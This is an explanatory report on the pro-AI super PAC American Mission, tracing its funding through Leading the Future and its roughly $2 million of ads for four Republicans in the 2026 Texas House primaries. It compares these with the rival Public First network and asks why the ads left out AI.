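# American Mission's advertising in the 2026 Texas congressional primaries

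## What is American Mission, and who pays for it?

American Mission is a super PAC, a kind of US political committee, that buys advertising for Republican candidates who favour light regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). It registered on 20 August 2025 with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that receives spending reports and enforces federal campaign finance law. Nearly all its money comes from a larger super PAC, Leading the Future, which gets almost all of its own from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the firm's two founders, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. Around the Texas primaries of March 2026, American Mission spent nearly $2 million on four Republicans running for the US House, all of whom won their seats in November.

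The group says on its website that its purpose is to back Republicans who "champion a pro-innovation, pro-AI vision" that keeps America the global leader in AI, and to oppose "those who do not". Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026), which the campaign finance watchdog filed with the FEC in May, quotes this alongside the mission statement of Think Big, the network's committee for Democratic races. The two statements are almost word for word the same, apart from the party.

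### Super PACs and the Texas calendar

Federal law limits how much any one donor may give to a candidate for Congress. A super PAC may accept contributions of any size from individuals, companies and unions, and may spend without limit, provided that it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its ads with them. The FEC formally calls these groups "independent expenditure only political committees". According to USAFacts' *Super PAC definition*, they date from 2010, when an appeals court decision, *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, struck down the caps on what donors could give to such groups.

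Super PACs exist to make independent expenditures. The FEC's *Making independent expenditures* defines these as spending on a message that expressly urges the election or defeat of a clearly identified candidate, made without consulting or cooperating with the candidate. As a super PAC, American Mission could therefore spend any amount on a television ad praising a candidate, but it could not give money to that candidate's campaign or ask the campaign what the ad should cover.

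This spending appears in Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings and in data from AdImpact, a private firm that tracks political advertising on television, radio and digital platforms. A group that makes a large independent expenditure must notify the FEC within one or two days, in a 24/48-hour report. Super PACs also file regular reports that name their donors. AdImpact's figures can differ from the FEC's because the FEC's also include costs such as production and text messages.

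Texas held its primaries, in which parties pick their nominees, on 3 March 2026. A candidate needs more than half the votes to win outright. If no one does, the top two compete in a runoff, and Texas held the runoffs on 26 May. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that retirements from Congress and a Republican-led redrawing of the district map in 2025 had left the state with an unusual number of open seats, meaning those where no sitting member is running.

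### The Leading the Future network

Leading the Future registered on 15 August 2025, five days before American Mission, and Think Big followed on 15 October. According to the launch announcement, preserved in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), super PACs would pay for election ads in both primaries and general elections, while nonprofits would develop policy, score legislators on their records and answer critics. By the end of October the network had a nonprofit, Build American AI, and Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that it planned to spend eight figures on advertising by the following spring.

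Nonprofits like Build American AI do not have to disclose their donors. They may run ads that name a candidate and comment on the candidate's record on AI. According to NOTUS, as long as they avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the only disclosure they have to make is an annual report to the tax authorities of the total amount they raised.

Leading the Future collects money from donors and, instead of buying election ads itself, passes it to American Mission for Republican races and Think Big for Democratic ones. This lets the same backers support candidates in both parties. Britney Gonzalez is treasurer of both Leading the Future and American Mission. Josh Vlasto, one of the network's two leaders, is treasurer of Think Big and a former press secretary to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer. The other leader, Zac Moffatt, runs Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that works for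 Republicans. Two more committees came later: American Mission Florida, which works in that state's own elections, and Building the Future, which supports candidates who favour data centres and began advertising in October 2026.

The founders of Leading the Future modelled it on Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry built for the 2024 elections. Andreessen Horowitz was among Fairshake's largest donors, and Vlasto was a spokesman. According to *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), Fairshake helped unseat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator sceptical of cryptocurrency, and spent $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost a Senate primary in California. The founders of Leading the Future hoped to repeat that success with AI.

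### Following the money

The 2025 sums appear in Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) to the FEC, apart from a gift that Joe Lonsdale's company made directly to American Mission. For 2026, Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, two journalists' databases built on FEC filings, supply the February dates, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* the transfer in the second quarter. In order of date, the money that bears on American Mission moved like this:

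| Date | From | To | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| 22 August 2025 | Perplexity, an AI search company | Leading the Future | $100,000 |
| 12 September 2025 | Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| By the end of 2025 | Lonsdale Enterprises | American Mission | $250,000 |
| 15 December 2025 | Leading the Future | American Mission | $5 million |
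| 11 February 2026 | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| 24 February 2026 | Leading the Future | American Mission | $5 million |
| April to June 2026 | Leading the Future | American Mission | $10 million |

By the middle of 2026, American Mission had taken in $20.25 million, about 99% of it from Leading the Future. Donors had given Leading the Future $75.1 million. Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave two thirds of that, and Greg and Anna Brockman gave almost all the rest, $12.5 million each in their own names. OpenAI itself is not among the donors in the filings.

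Campaign Legal Center counts the Andreessen Horowitz money twice. The firm made the first gift through its management company, and Leading the Future's filing attributes half of that gift to each founder, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, as the rules for partnerships require. Campaign Legal Center lists $50 million from the firm and another $25 million from each founder. Its headline figure of more than $125 million from a handful of investors matches the sum of that list, but without the double counting the total is about $75 million.

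Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data analysis company Palantir, was one of the network's announced backers, but the recorded gift from Lonsdale Enterprises, which appears to be Lonsdale's company, went directly to American Mission. The gift was tiny compared with American Mission's other funding, but it probably paid for the opening ads. American Mission's first listed payment for airtime, $235,000, is dated 12 December 2025, three days before the first transfer from Leading the Future, and no other contribution is on record. The second transfer arrived a week before the Texas primary.

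The network's own totals are much higher than these. It announced more than $100 million in commitments at its launch. In January 2026 it said that all its groups had together raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and still had $70 million in the bank, and by April it was announcing more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. The filings for the end of 2025 show that Leading the Future received $50.3 million, including about $210,000 in bank interest. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) put the combined cash of the super PAC and its affiliates at $49.6 million.

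Some of the gap must be money in groups that do not report to the FEC, because the two cash figures, which exclude pledges, differ by about $20 million. Some may be pledges that donors had not yet paid, since the second $25 million from Andreessen and Horowitz came only in February. Nobody outside the network can say how the rest is divided. Even the known payments to Build American AI are unclear. NOTUS reported that Leading the Future gave it $5 million in 2025, but the filing lists a single donation of $500,000.

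### What the network wants

The network says in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that its main goal is to elect members of both parties who support a federal AI policy in place of differing state ones. When a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, it is called preemption.

AI companies offer the same systems across the whole country. If each state sets its own rules, a company has to work out and satisfy all of them, or build to the strictest. Supporters of a single national standard say this patchwork causes confusion and slows innovation. California, where much of the industry is based, has passed several laws on AI development, and other states have followed or are considering it. The network also argues that delay at home would give China the lead in a technology that matters for national security and jobs. Collin McCune, the head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote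 that without the right policies "we risk ceding the future of AI".

People who want states to keep their powers answer that Congress is gridlocked, and that states can act sooner and fit their rules to local needs. The Texas Tribune reported that members of the Congress elected in 2024 had introduced hundreds of AI bills, all of which had stalled by the spring of 2026.

A strict federal framework would satisfy many people who now defend state laws, but a weak one would amount to deregulation. Moffatt and Vlasto say they want a framework that "protects the safety of users, families, and communities", but the launch announcement named no safety rule the network would support. NOTUS called the phrase "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws. That is a hostile reading, though the record of the network's backers gives it some support. In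 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI both favoured a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

### The dispute in December 2025

In 2025, the House passed that moratorium as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's large tax and spending package. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas pushed to limit state AI laws through the Senate's version, but the Senate dropped the provision after opposition from both parties. A second attempt in Congress that year also failed.

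The network's first candidate ads appeared in December. American Mission bought one for Chris Gober, a Republican running in Texas, and Think Big bought one against Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator in New York who had written one of the first state AI safety laws. In the same week, Gold reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that Trump planned to sign an executive order to preempt state AI rules in favour of a single federal "rulebook", though nobody yet knew what that would involve. The administration argued, much as the network did, that state rules threatened an industry it regarded as a national security priority. But a president cannot repeal a state's law by executive order, and a general override would still have to pass Congress, where it had just failed twice. House Democrats were setting up a commission on AI to develop policy with companies and others.

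Public opinion did not favour the industry. In a September 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. The Pew Research Center found in November that Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Meta had meanwhile set up its own super PAC, partly to fight state regulation.

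The Public First network opposes Leading the Future. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded it in 2025 to support candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Its main organisation is a nonprofit, Public First Action, whose aims include keeping the states' authority over AI, protecting whistleblowers at AI companies and requiring the makers of advanced systems to tell the authorities in advance what they are doing. The network's super PACs are divided by party, as Leading the Future's are: Defending Our Values backs Republicans, Jobs and Democracy backs Democrats, and a third, Public First PAC, works with both. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, gave Public First Action $20 million in early 2026 and was its only disclosed donor as of April. Like Build American AI, Public First Action does not have to name its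 other donors. Carson said it had more than $50 million in cash that month, about as much as Leading the Future then held, but Axios judged in the summer that the safety groups had raised far less than the industry overall.

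## How much did it spend in Texas, on whom and when?

American Mission spent $1,966,928 on four Republicans in the Texas primaries and runoffs, and made all the payments between 12 December 2025 and 11 March 2026. It spent another $202,539 in the general election on a fifth, Nathaniel Moran, the incumbent in the 1st district, bringing its Texas total to $2,169,467.

The dates and amounts below are from Transformer, which lists each payment reported to the FEC. An appendix to Campaign Legal Center's complaint lists the same payments for the primaries and the purpose American Mission gave for each. "Placement" means buying airtime or online ad space, and "production" means making the ads. Transformer assigns the Moran money to the general election but gives no exact date.

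| Date | Candidate and district | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Chris Gober, 10th | $235,000 | Placement |
| 16 December 2025 | Chris Gober, 10th | $8,525 | Production |
| 20 January 2026 | Chris Gober, 10th | $354,025 | Placement and production |
| 21 January 2026 | Chris Gober, 10th | $150,000 | Digital placement and production, text messages |
| 20 February 2026 | Jessica Steinmann, 8th | $511,025 | Placement and production |
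| 4 March 2026 | Jace Yarbrough, 32nd | $68,946 | Placement and production |
| 4 March 2026 | Jace Yarbrough, 32nd | $60,421 | Placement |
| 9 March 2026 | Tom Sell, 19th | $301,350 | Placement, production and text messages |
| 11 March 2026 | Tom Sell, 19th | $277,636 | Placement |
| General election | Nathaniel Moran, 1st | $202,539 | Not listed |

Gober accounts for $747,550 of this, Sell for $578,986, Steinmann for $511,025 and Yarbrough for $129,367.

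American Mission spent more in Texas than in any other state in its first months. Campaign Legal Center counted $4,123,003 in independent expenditures by the group up to 20 April. About 48% of that was spent on the four Texas candidates, about 40% on two candidates in Georgia, and the rest on one in North Carolina. The Texas share shrank as other states held their primaries. By 22 June the whole Leading the Future network had spent $26.3 million on candidates of both parties, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an online tracker built on public filings. Spending on the four Texans was about 7% of that total.

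Several of the sums are close to half a million dollars. The two January payments for Gober totaled $504,025, and the Steinmann payment was $511,025. American Mission also spent $509,067 on Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, made four payments of exactly $555,568 on one day in February for two candidates in Illinois. The network appears to have bought a standard package at a similar price in each district, though nobody at the network has said so.

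### Before and after the vote of 3 March

American Mission appears to have supported only Gober and Steinmann before Texans voted on 3 March. It spent $1,258,575 on the two, or 64% of its total for the four candidates. It spent the rest after the first round.

The Gober payments began almost twelve weeks before the primary and ended on 21 January, nearly four weeks before early voting opened on 17 February. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in mid-February that Gober's campaign had raised $1.05 million, more than four times as much as any other candidate still in the race. American Mission's spending on Gober came to about 70% of that amount.

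American Mission paid for its ad supporting Steinmann much later and all at once, on 20 February. That was three days into early voting, so some people may have voted before they could see the ad.

It is unclear whether the Yarbrough ads ran before the primary on 3 March, because both payments are dated 4 March. A group must give the FEC both the payment date and the date the ad reached the public for an independent expenditure, but the trackers show only the payment date. American Mission could in principle have run the ads before the vote and paid for them afterwards.

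That is unlikely. Where both dates are visible, American Mission paid before the ads ran. Its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) on Kevin Hern, a Senate candidate in Oklahoma, lists payments on 5 and 8 June for ads that reached the public on 9 June, and the group filed it on 10 June. PaidForPolitics' *Late money* explains that groups normally have 48 hours to report spending of $10,000 or more, but in the last 20 days before an election they must report anything from $1,000 within 24 hours. A report on ads that ran before the primary would therefore have been due by about 4 March, but *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* logged the first Yarbrough filing on 8 March. That log is weak evidence by itself, since it didn't record Gober's full total until 5 March, six weeks after the last payment. But Transformer also classes all the Yarbrough money as runoff spending.

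If so, most of that money probably had little effect. Yarbrough's runoff never took place because the second-place finisher withdrew. American Mission made no further payments in the district.

The Texas Tribune reported that American Mission stayed out of the 19th district primary, then spent about $579,000 on Sell in the first weeks of the runoff campaign. The group made the payments six and eight days after the primary and spent nothing more on the race in the eleven weeks before the runoff on 26 May.

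American Mission was still the biggest spender in that contest. In mid-May The Texas Tribune put the Sell campaign's ad spending at under $200,000 and that of Sell's opponent, Abraham Enriquez, at less than $5,000. Another super PAC, Conservatives for American Excellence, had spent just over $40,000 on mail for Sell.

These sums were not exceptional for outside groups in Texas, though. Such groups had spent close to $6 million on seven congressional runoffs by then, and American Mission's spending on Sell was about a tenth of that. Protect Progress, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, had spent more than $2.1 million on a single Democratic runoff in Houston, which was more than American Mission spent on all four of its candidates.

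The money for Moran fits what the Leading the Future network did elsewhere in the autumn. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the AI super PACs cut their spending sharply after the primaries. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and the Leading the Future network had spent modestly and mostly in safe seats.

### Why the published figures differ

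AdImpact put the cost of airing American Mission's Gober ad at about $372,000, half of what the FEC filings show the group spent on Gober. Part of the gap is production and text messages, which only the filings include. AdImpact's figure also covers just one ad.

Production cannot explain much of the gap between the FEC and AdImpact figures, since it has cost around $9,000 when American Mission has listed it separately. The January payment of $150,000 covered digital ads and text messages. Even if AdImpact missed all of that, the filings would still show $589,025 in payments mainly for placement, leaving more than $200,000 unexplained. American Mission may have run other ads for Gober or paid commissions that AdImpact does not see, or AdImpact may have underestimated the price of the airtime. The FEC figure is the better measure of what American Mission spent, while AdImpact's is closer to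 the cost of showing that one ad to voters.

The Texas Tribune also reported, based on AdImpact's data, that American Mission accounted for nearly half of all ad spending on Gober's behalf in the primary. If that share was calculated from the $372,000, then everyone supporting Gober, including the campaign, spent a little over $744,000 on ads. Comparing the $747,550 from the filings with that total would wrongly make American Mission look responsible for nearly all the advertising.

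The Texas Tribune reported that American Mission had spent nearly $600,000 airing an ad about Sell, and cited AdImpact's figure of under $200,000 for Sell's campaign. The larger figure matches the FEC total, so the two are not quite comparable. American Mission therefore probably outspent the campaign by less than three to one.

A higher figure of about $991,000 that has also circulated for Gober appears to count the December payments twice. Adding those payments, $243,525, to the true total of $747,550 a second time gives $991,075. The error is easy to make with FEC data because a super PAC reports an independent expenditure in a 24/48-hour report soon after the ad runs and again in its next regular report. American Mission's report for the end of 2025 would have repeated the December payments but not those of January.

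### The $5 million plan

On 23 February, eight days before the primary, the Washington news outlet Punchbowl News ran a story headlined "Pro-AI Network to Spend $5M in Texas GOP Primaries", which Campaign Legal Center cites in its complaint. The filings show far less spending. If the $5 million included what American Mission had already spent on Gober and Steinmann, the network fell about $3 million short. If the $5 million was all new spending, American Mission spent $708,353 of it, or 14%.

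The most likely explanation is that the network set money aside for runoffs that never took place. Ten Republicans were running in Gober's district, and Mark Jones, a political scientist at Rice University, told The Texas Tribune in February that the race would probably go to a runoff. Neither that race nor Steinmann's did. Yarbrough's opponent then withdrew, so Sell was the only one of the four candidates who still had a runoff.

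Some of the money may also have gone through Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, whose issue ads do not appear in these filings. Later, in May, Leading the Future endorsed 16 state legislators in eight states, including Texas, and promoted them through Build American AI without disclosing the amounts. But there is no direct evidence that the nonprofit spent anything on the congressional primaries in March.

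Leading the Future made its second transfer to American Mission, of $5 million, the day after the Punchbowl story. The match with the amount in the story proves little, because the first transfer was the same size and American Mission spent more in Georgia over the next two months than it did in Texas. The network also does not always spend less than it announces. On 11 March it pledged $500,000 to support Clay Fuller in a Georgia special election, and by early April it had spent $687,000.

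### The rival network spent more in the end

The Public First network, which wants stronger AI safeguards, started spending in Texas later than American Mission but eventually spent more. Its super PACs made all their payments for the first round between 19 and 25 February. Defending Our Values supported two Republicans, Carlos De La Cruz in the 35th district and Alex Mealer in the 9th, while Jobs and Democracy supported the Democrat Colin Allred in the 33rd.

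The mid-March figures for these three candidates are from The Texas Tribune, and those for the whole cycle are from Transformer:

| Spender | Candidates | By mid-March 2026 | Whole cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Mission | Gober, Steinmann, Yarbrough, Sell | $1.97 million | $1.97 million |
| American Mission | Moran | None | $203,000 |
| Defending Our Values | De La Cruz | $480,000 | $1.49 million |
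| Defending Our Values | Mealer | $234,000 | $1.00 million |
| Jobs and Democracy | Allred | $150,000 | $400,000 |

By mid-March the Public First network had spent about $864,000, less than half of American Mission's total. Transformer's list of individual payments gives about $10,000 less, and the whole difference is in the figure for Mealer. By the end of the cycle the Public First network had spent about $2.9 million, a third more than American Mission.

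Most of the increase came in the runoffs, where all three of its candidates were competing. The Texas Tribune reported in mid-May that Defending Our Values had spent over $560,000 on the 35th district runoff and over $400,000 on the 9th district runoff. The group then spent roughly $450,000 more supporting De La Cruz in the last two weeks. After the runoff, it spent nearly $300,000 more on Mealer, a larger sum than American Mission spent on Moran.

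The total for the 9th district includes $98,042 spent against Mealer's runoff opponent, the state legislator Briscoe Cain. This was the only money either network spent against a candidate for Congress in Texas. All of American Mission's spending in Texas supported its own candidates.

American Mission accounted for just under 70% of AI-related spending in the state's congressional races through mid-March, based on The Texas Tribune's figures for individual candidates. The Tribune put the share at "more than three quarters", but its candidate figures add up to about $2.83 million, which agrees with the total of more than $2.8 million it gives elsewhere in the article. Using the inflated $991,000 for Gober would raise the share only to 72%. The share was lower before the vote on 3 March, at around 60%, because American Mission had not yet made its payments for Yarbrough and Sell. Over the whole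 cycle it was 43%.

None of these totals includes Meta, whose Texas group spent more than $1.2 million on primaries for state offices.

The two networks never spent in the same Texas race, but both spent in New York's 12th district. By Sledge's count, they spent $21.3 million there supporting or opposing Alex Bores in the Democratic primary. That was almost ten times what American Mission spent in Texas over the whole cycle, and more than two fifths of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on primaries nationwide.

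## What did the ads say, and why did they not mention AI?

American Mission's ads promoted its Texas candidates on conservative themes or their life stories. None of the ads that reporters have described mentioned AI. The closest was a line about technology and China in the ad for Chris Gober. But on the day the network released the Gober ad, it also released one in New York that condemned a candidate's views on AI by name.

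### The Texas ads

American Mission's December 2025 ad for Gober called him a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior", short for Donald Trump's slogan "Make America Great Again". The ad also said that "as a lawyer, Gober defended President Trump against the radical left", and that he supported "American technology investment right here in Texas, so we can defeat China", according to Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*.

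The claim that Gober defended Trump was exaggerated. Popular Information points out that he had represented America PAC, Elon Musk's pro-Trump super PAC, which is not the same as representing Trump.

The technology line is the only sign of what the sponsor wanted. A viewer who knew that AI investors were paying for the ad might have taken "technology investment" to mean AI companies and their data centres. Other viewers would probably have heard a familiar promise of jobs and toughness on China. Gober used similar language when he told Gold that he wanted America to win "the global technology race".

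American Mission ran a television ad for Jessica Steinmann promising that she would "promote and advance American innovation", back law enforcement and make life more affordable, according to The Texas Tribune. The network often uses the word "innovation". American Mission's website describes a "pro-innovation, pro-AI vision", but the Steinmann ad did not mention AI.

The Texas Tribune reported that the ad for Tom Sell was biographical and never mentioned AI. The paper did not describe any line about technology or innovation, so the ad may have had even less to do with its sponsor's agenda than the other two.

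It is unclear what American Mission told voters about Jace Yarbrough, because the Texas Tribune reported the spending but not the content of the ads. The same gap exists for Nathaniel Moran, whom the group supported in the autumn. American Mission also paid for text messages in the Gober and Sell races, which may have been worded differently from the television ads. Only the Gober ad is known to have used the MAGA label, so there is not enough evidence to describe the whole Texas campaign that way.

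### The ads against Alex Bores

Think Big aimed its first ad at Alex Bores, the New York State Assembly member running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state bill requiring AI companies with more than $100 million in revenue to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents.

In the script that Popular Information quotes, Think Big said that Bores wanted "dysfunctional bureaucrats" in charge of AI, and warned that this would mean less innovation and fewer jobs in New York without making people safer. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) also quotes a warning about a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules, which is the network's main argument for a single federal law. The slogan "Wrong on AI. Wrong for Congress" appears in Institute for Family Studies' *Tech moguls close to Trump see the midterms as a path* (2025).

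Even here, the network did not tell voters that AI was good or needed less regulation. It used the public's worries about AI against Bores, who wanted stricter rules, by arguing that he was the wrong person to make the rules and that his rules would not keep people safe. A later ad in the race similarly brought up his support from technology billionaires and asked, "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?"

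One of those billionaires was Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder convicted of fraud. Think Big's first ad claimed that groups he had funded were backing Bores. Popular Information called this inaccurate because Bores's donors merely came from the effective altruism movement, some of whose groups Bankman-Fried had supported. But Wieder, in *'I got crushed'*, reports that Bankman-Fried's super PAC spent $100,000 on Bores's first Assembly race in 2022, so the claim had some basis, although that money was for an earlier election.

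New York's governor persuaded legislators to weaken the RAISE Act's reporting requirements and penalties before signing it. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) reports that Leading the Future came to support the final version. The network continued to oppose Bores, largely because he had pushed for a stricter one.

By January 2026 Think Big was also attacking Bores over his former job at Palantir. City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) describes a second ad, in which Think Big accused him of making hundreds of thousands of dollars from "building and selling the tech for ICE", the federal immigration enforcement agency. Bores said he had never worked on Palantir's contract with ICE, and his campaign demanded that Think Big stop running the ad.

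Within two months, the same network had praised a Republican in Texas for defending Trump and attacked a Democrat in Manhattan for helping with deportations. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was one of the network's donors. When City & State asked about this, Josh Vlasto, the network's co-leader, said Lonsdale had given to American Mission, not Think Big.

### Did the network avoid AI because voters distrust it?

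The Texas Tribune suggests that the ads left out AI partly because voters distrust it. It reports that most voters are sceptical of AI and do not want data centres in their communities, and that most ads from AI super PACs do not mention the subject. The 2025 polls from Gallup and Pew also support this explanation. Most adults wanted to keep AI safety rules, and Republicans were about as worried as Democrats, so campaigning for AI in a Republican primary may have been risky.

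The network's own polling looks much better for the industry. Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026) reports that RMG Research surveyed 1,000 registered voters online for Leading the Future in May 2026. Of those voters, 52% expected AI to have a positive impact and 36% a negative one. Among Republican voters, 60% expected a positive impact.

Even if that is right, one reason not to mention AI to Republicans is that someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still want the government to keep safety rules. The Gallup and RMG results could therefore both be accurate. American Mission was trying to elect people who favour lighter regulation, and the Gallup question is closer to that issue. The network also had an interest in publishing a favourable result, and it ran the RMG survey after it had finished advertising for the four candidates.

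The same Axios article cites a Gallup survey in which only 18% of Americans aged 14 to 29 felt hopeful about AI. Young people's views matter less for these races because older people cast most of the votes in Republican primaries. All these polls are national, and none measures the views of the people who decided the Texas races.

The network's leaders evidently know they have a problem with public opinion. According to Axios, they believe that getting more people to use AI, even just by downloading apps, will help counter the "AI-doomer" sentiment in many surveys. The Gober and Steinmann ads kept the network's themes of investment, innovation and competition with China but left out "AI", apparently because their makers thought the term was likely to put people off.

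But distrust of AI does not explain why groups on the other side of the issue also left it out of their ads. The Public First network wants stronger safeguards, the popular position in the Gallup poll. If distrust were the main influence on these ads, the network's super PACs should have been eager to talk about AI. Instead, Defending Our Values, its Republican super PAC, ran ads in Texas for Carlos De La Cruz that promoted Trump's endorsement and did not mention AI.

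The Public First network made the same choice in Utah, in a race where AI was already a local issue. A proposed data centre near the Great Salt Lake had caused controversy over water, and both candidates in the Republican primary for the 3rd district had called for more openness about the project. The network said it supported Celeste Maloy because she had "worked the issue" of AI regulation. But an ad supporting her, which Wieder quotes, began, "President Trump said it best, 'Celeste Maloy will never let you down.'"

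### Do voters care enough about AI?

A simpler possibility is that few people choose a candidate because of AI. If so, mentioning it would waste part of a short ad, whichever side the sponsor was on. This would explain why both networks usually left it out, and why New York was the exception. Bores had made AI regulation his best-known issue, so voters there would hear about it anyway.

In that race, the Public First network spoke about AI as openly as its opponents did. It told voters that Bores, a computer engineer, "saw how dangerous unregulated AI could be" and wrote the RAISE Act to hold large technology companies accountable. But even in that race, Think Big soon switched to attacking Bores over ICE. City & State expected the primary to focus on how the candidates would fight Trump's agenda, and thought tying Bores to immigration enforcement could be an effective attack in such a Democratic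 district.

There is less direct evidence on how much voters care about AI than on how much they trust it. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (February 2026) reported that the rival groups were preparing to reward or punish candidates regardless of how highly voters ranked AI as a priority, but that doesn't show how voters ranked it.

AI was probably also becoming more important to voters during the campaign. By April, Axios described it as increasingly a key election issue, and in June Michigan Public reported growing discomfort about its effects on jobs, energy bills and society. American Mission paid for the Texas ads between December and March, so low voter interest is a better explanation for leaving AI out of them than for leaving it out of similar ads later in the year.

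### Using whatever message wins

The network wanted allies in Congress, and it could get them without persuading voters to share its views on AI. A voter who supported Gober out of loyalty to Trump helped American Mission as much as one who agreed with it about AI regulation.

In a statement that WFMD quotes, Leading the Future promised a mix of television, digital ads, mail and texts to make sure "our candidates are defined early". In campaign language, to "define" a candidate is to give voters their first strong impression of that person. This matters a great deal in a crowded primary for an open seat, where many voters know little about anyone on the ballot.

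The messages varied by audience. In Oregon, an ad for Democratic congresswoman Val Hoyle, whom the network supported, praised her for "standing up to big pharma" and fighting for local jobs. Wieder remarks that the AI groups' ad text is so generic that an AI might have written it.

Gober had also supplied the message that American Mission used for him. He entered the race in October 2025 saying that "President Trump needs proven allies who know how to beat the Left", according to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk PAC's Lawyer Files for Congressional Seat in Texas* (2025). American Mission could take that theme from the news without contacting his campaign. Club for Growth, a free-market group that endorsed him two weeks after the ad, similarly calls him a "conservative warrior" in its profile, *Chris Gober*.

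Mentioning Trump was also common in Republican ads. Wesleyan Media Project's *Trump Mentioned in 55% of Congressional TV Airings* (2026) found that, from January 2025 until June 2026, more than 70% of broadcast television ads supporting Republican House and Senate candidates mentioned the president.

Groups with no connection to AI also run ads about issues other than their own. In the 9th district runoff, a super PAC with ties to the Club for Growth attacked Briscoe Cain for taking campaign contributions from the developers of Colony Ridge, a housing project that Republicans had criticised for selling land to undocumented immigrants. The Club for Growth campaigns mainly for lower spending and free markets, but immigration was a better way to reach voters in the runoff.

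This is the best explanation of the ads as a whole, and it includes the other two. AI would have been a winning message only if Texas Republicans both cared about it and agreed with the network. Without the network's private research, it is hard to say which condition was missing. The network's leaders don't appear to have publicly explained why the ads left out AI.

The network had an early warning that making AI the subject could backfire. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, wrote in November that the network had "missed" with its first target, because Bores was not close to the front of the field when it singled him out. Bores thanked the super PAC for drawing attention to AI regulation, and Michigan Public judged just before the vote that the flood of ads had mostly raised his profile, but he lost the primary in June. The network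 had little reason to start an argument about AI when it wanted to help a candidate.

### The example of crypto

The cryptocurrency industry had already shown that a group could campaign for its interests without mentioning them. In the Houston runoff between two Democratic members of Congress, the crypto-funded Protect Progress ran ads for Christian Menefee, who was 40 years younger than his opponent, Al Green. The group told voters that the Democrats had been "running on the past" and that it was time to "pass the torch". The Texas Tribune noted that the group never mentioned cryptocurrency.

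Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that Leading the Future copied, did not need voters to like cryptocurrency. It spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections and backed candidates in both parties. Congress later passed a major law on stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, and CNBC presents the law as a result of the spending. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Wieder that crypto companies had learned there was "no substitute for building up political power".

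AI may be harder to keep out of a campaign than cryptocurrency, which most people can ignore if they don't own any. People may encounter AI at work or hear about a data centre planned nearby. Opponents can then raise the subject and ask who is paying for the ads. That risk was smaller in Texas than in New York because the rival AI network stayed out of American Mission's races.

### Was the network hiding something?

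Critics say the ads leave out AI to conceal the sponsor's interest. The Texas Tribune wrote that the AI groups on both sides had "shrouded their connections to the industry" by using generic names and running ads that do not mention AI. Citation Needed adds that passing money through several committees and a nonprofit obscures where it came from.

The network talks openly about its aims elsewhere, so secrecy alone doesn't explain why the primary ads left out AI. Its other leader, Zac Moffatt, told Fox News after the first primaries that it was supporting candidates "who understand the need for a national regulatory framework on AI". It also runs ads about AI policy through its nonprofit, Build American AI.

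But a Fox News interview doesn't help someone who sees only the ad. Viewers in Manhattan could at least tell that the people attacking Bores had strong views on AI law. Viewers in Texas saw a message about Trump, policing or a candidate's life from a group whose name did not suggest a link to AI, so they had no particular reason to look further.

The split between the super PACs and the nonprofit makes this worse. Build American AI, the nonprofit, argues openly for the industry's agenda but does not have to disclose its donors. American Mission, a super PAC, discloses its donors, but its Texas ads left the agenda out. Voters therefore tended to see either the agenda or the donors' names, and rarely both.

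Molly White, an independent researcher who writes Citation Needed, told Michigan Public that a major purpose of AI spending is "sending a message to other candidates" who might take a position on regulation. If she is right, an ad can do this without mentioning AI, because politicians follow who spends money in elections and already know who paid for it.

### Did the White House influence the message?

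The network also had to worry about the White House. In October 2025, NBC News reported that the White House was angry that AI investors were funding a group that had hired Vlasto, a former Schumer aide, and would support Democrats. A person familiar with Trump's thinking called it "a slap in the face".

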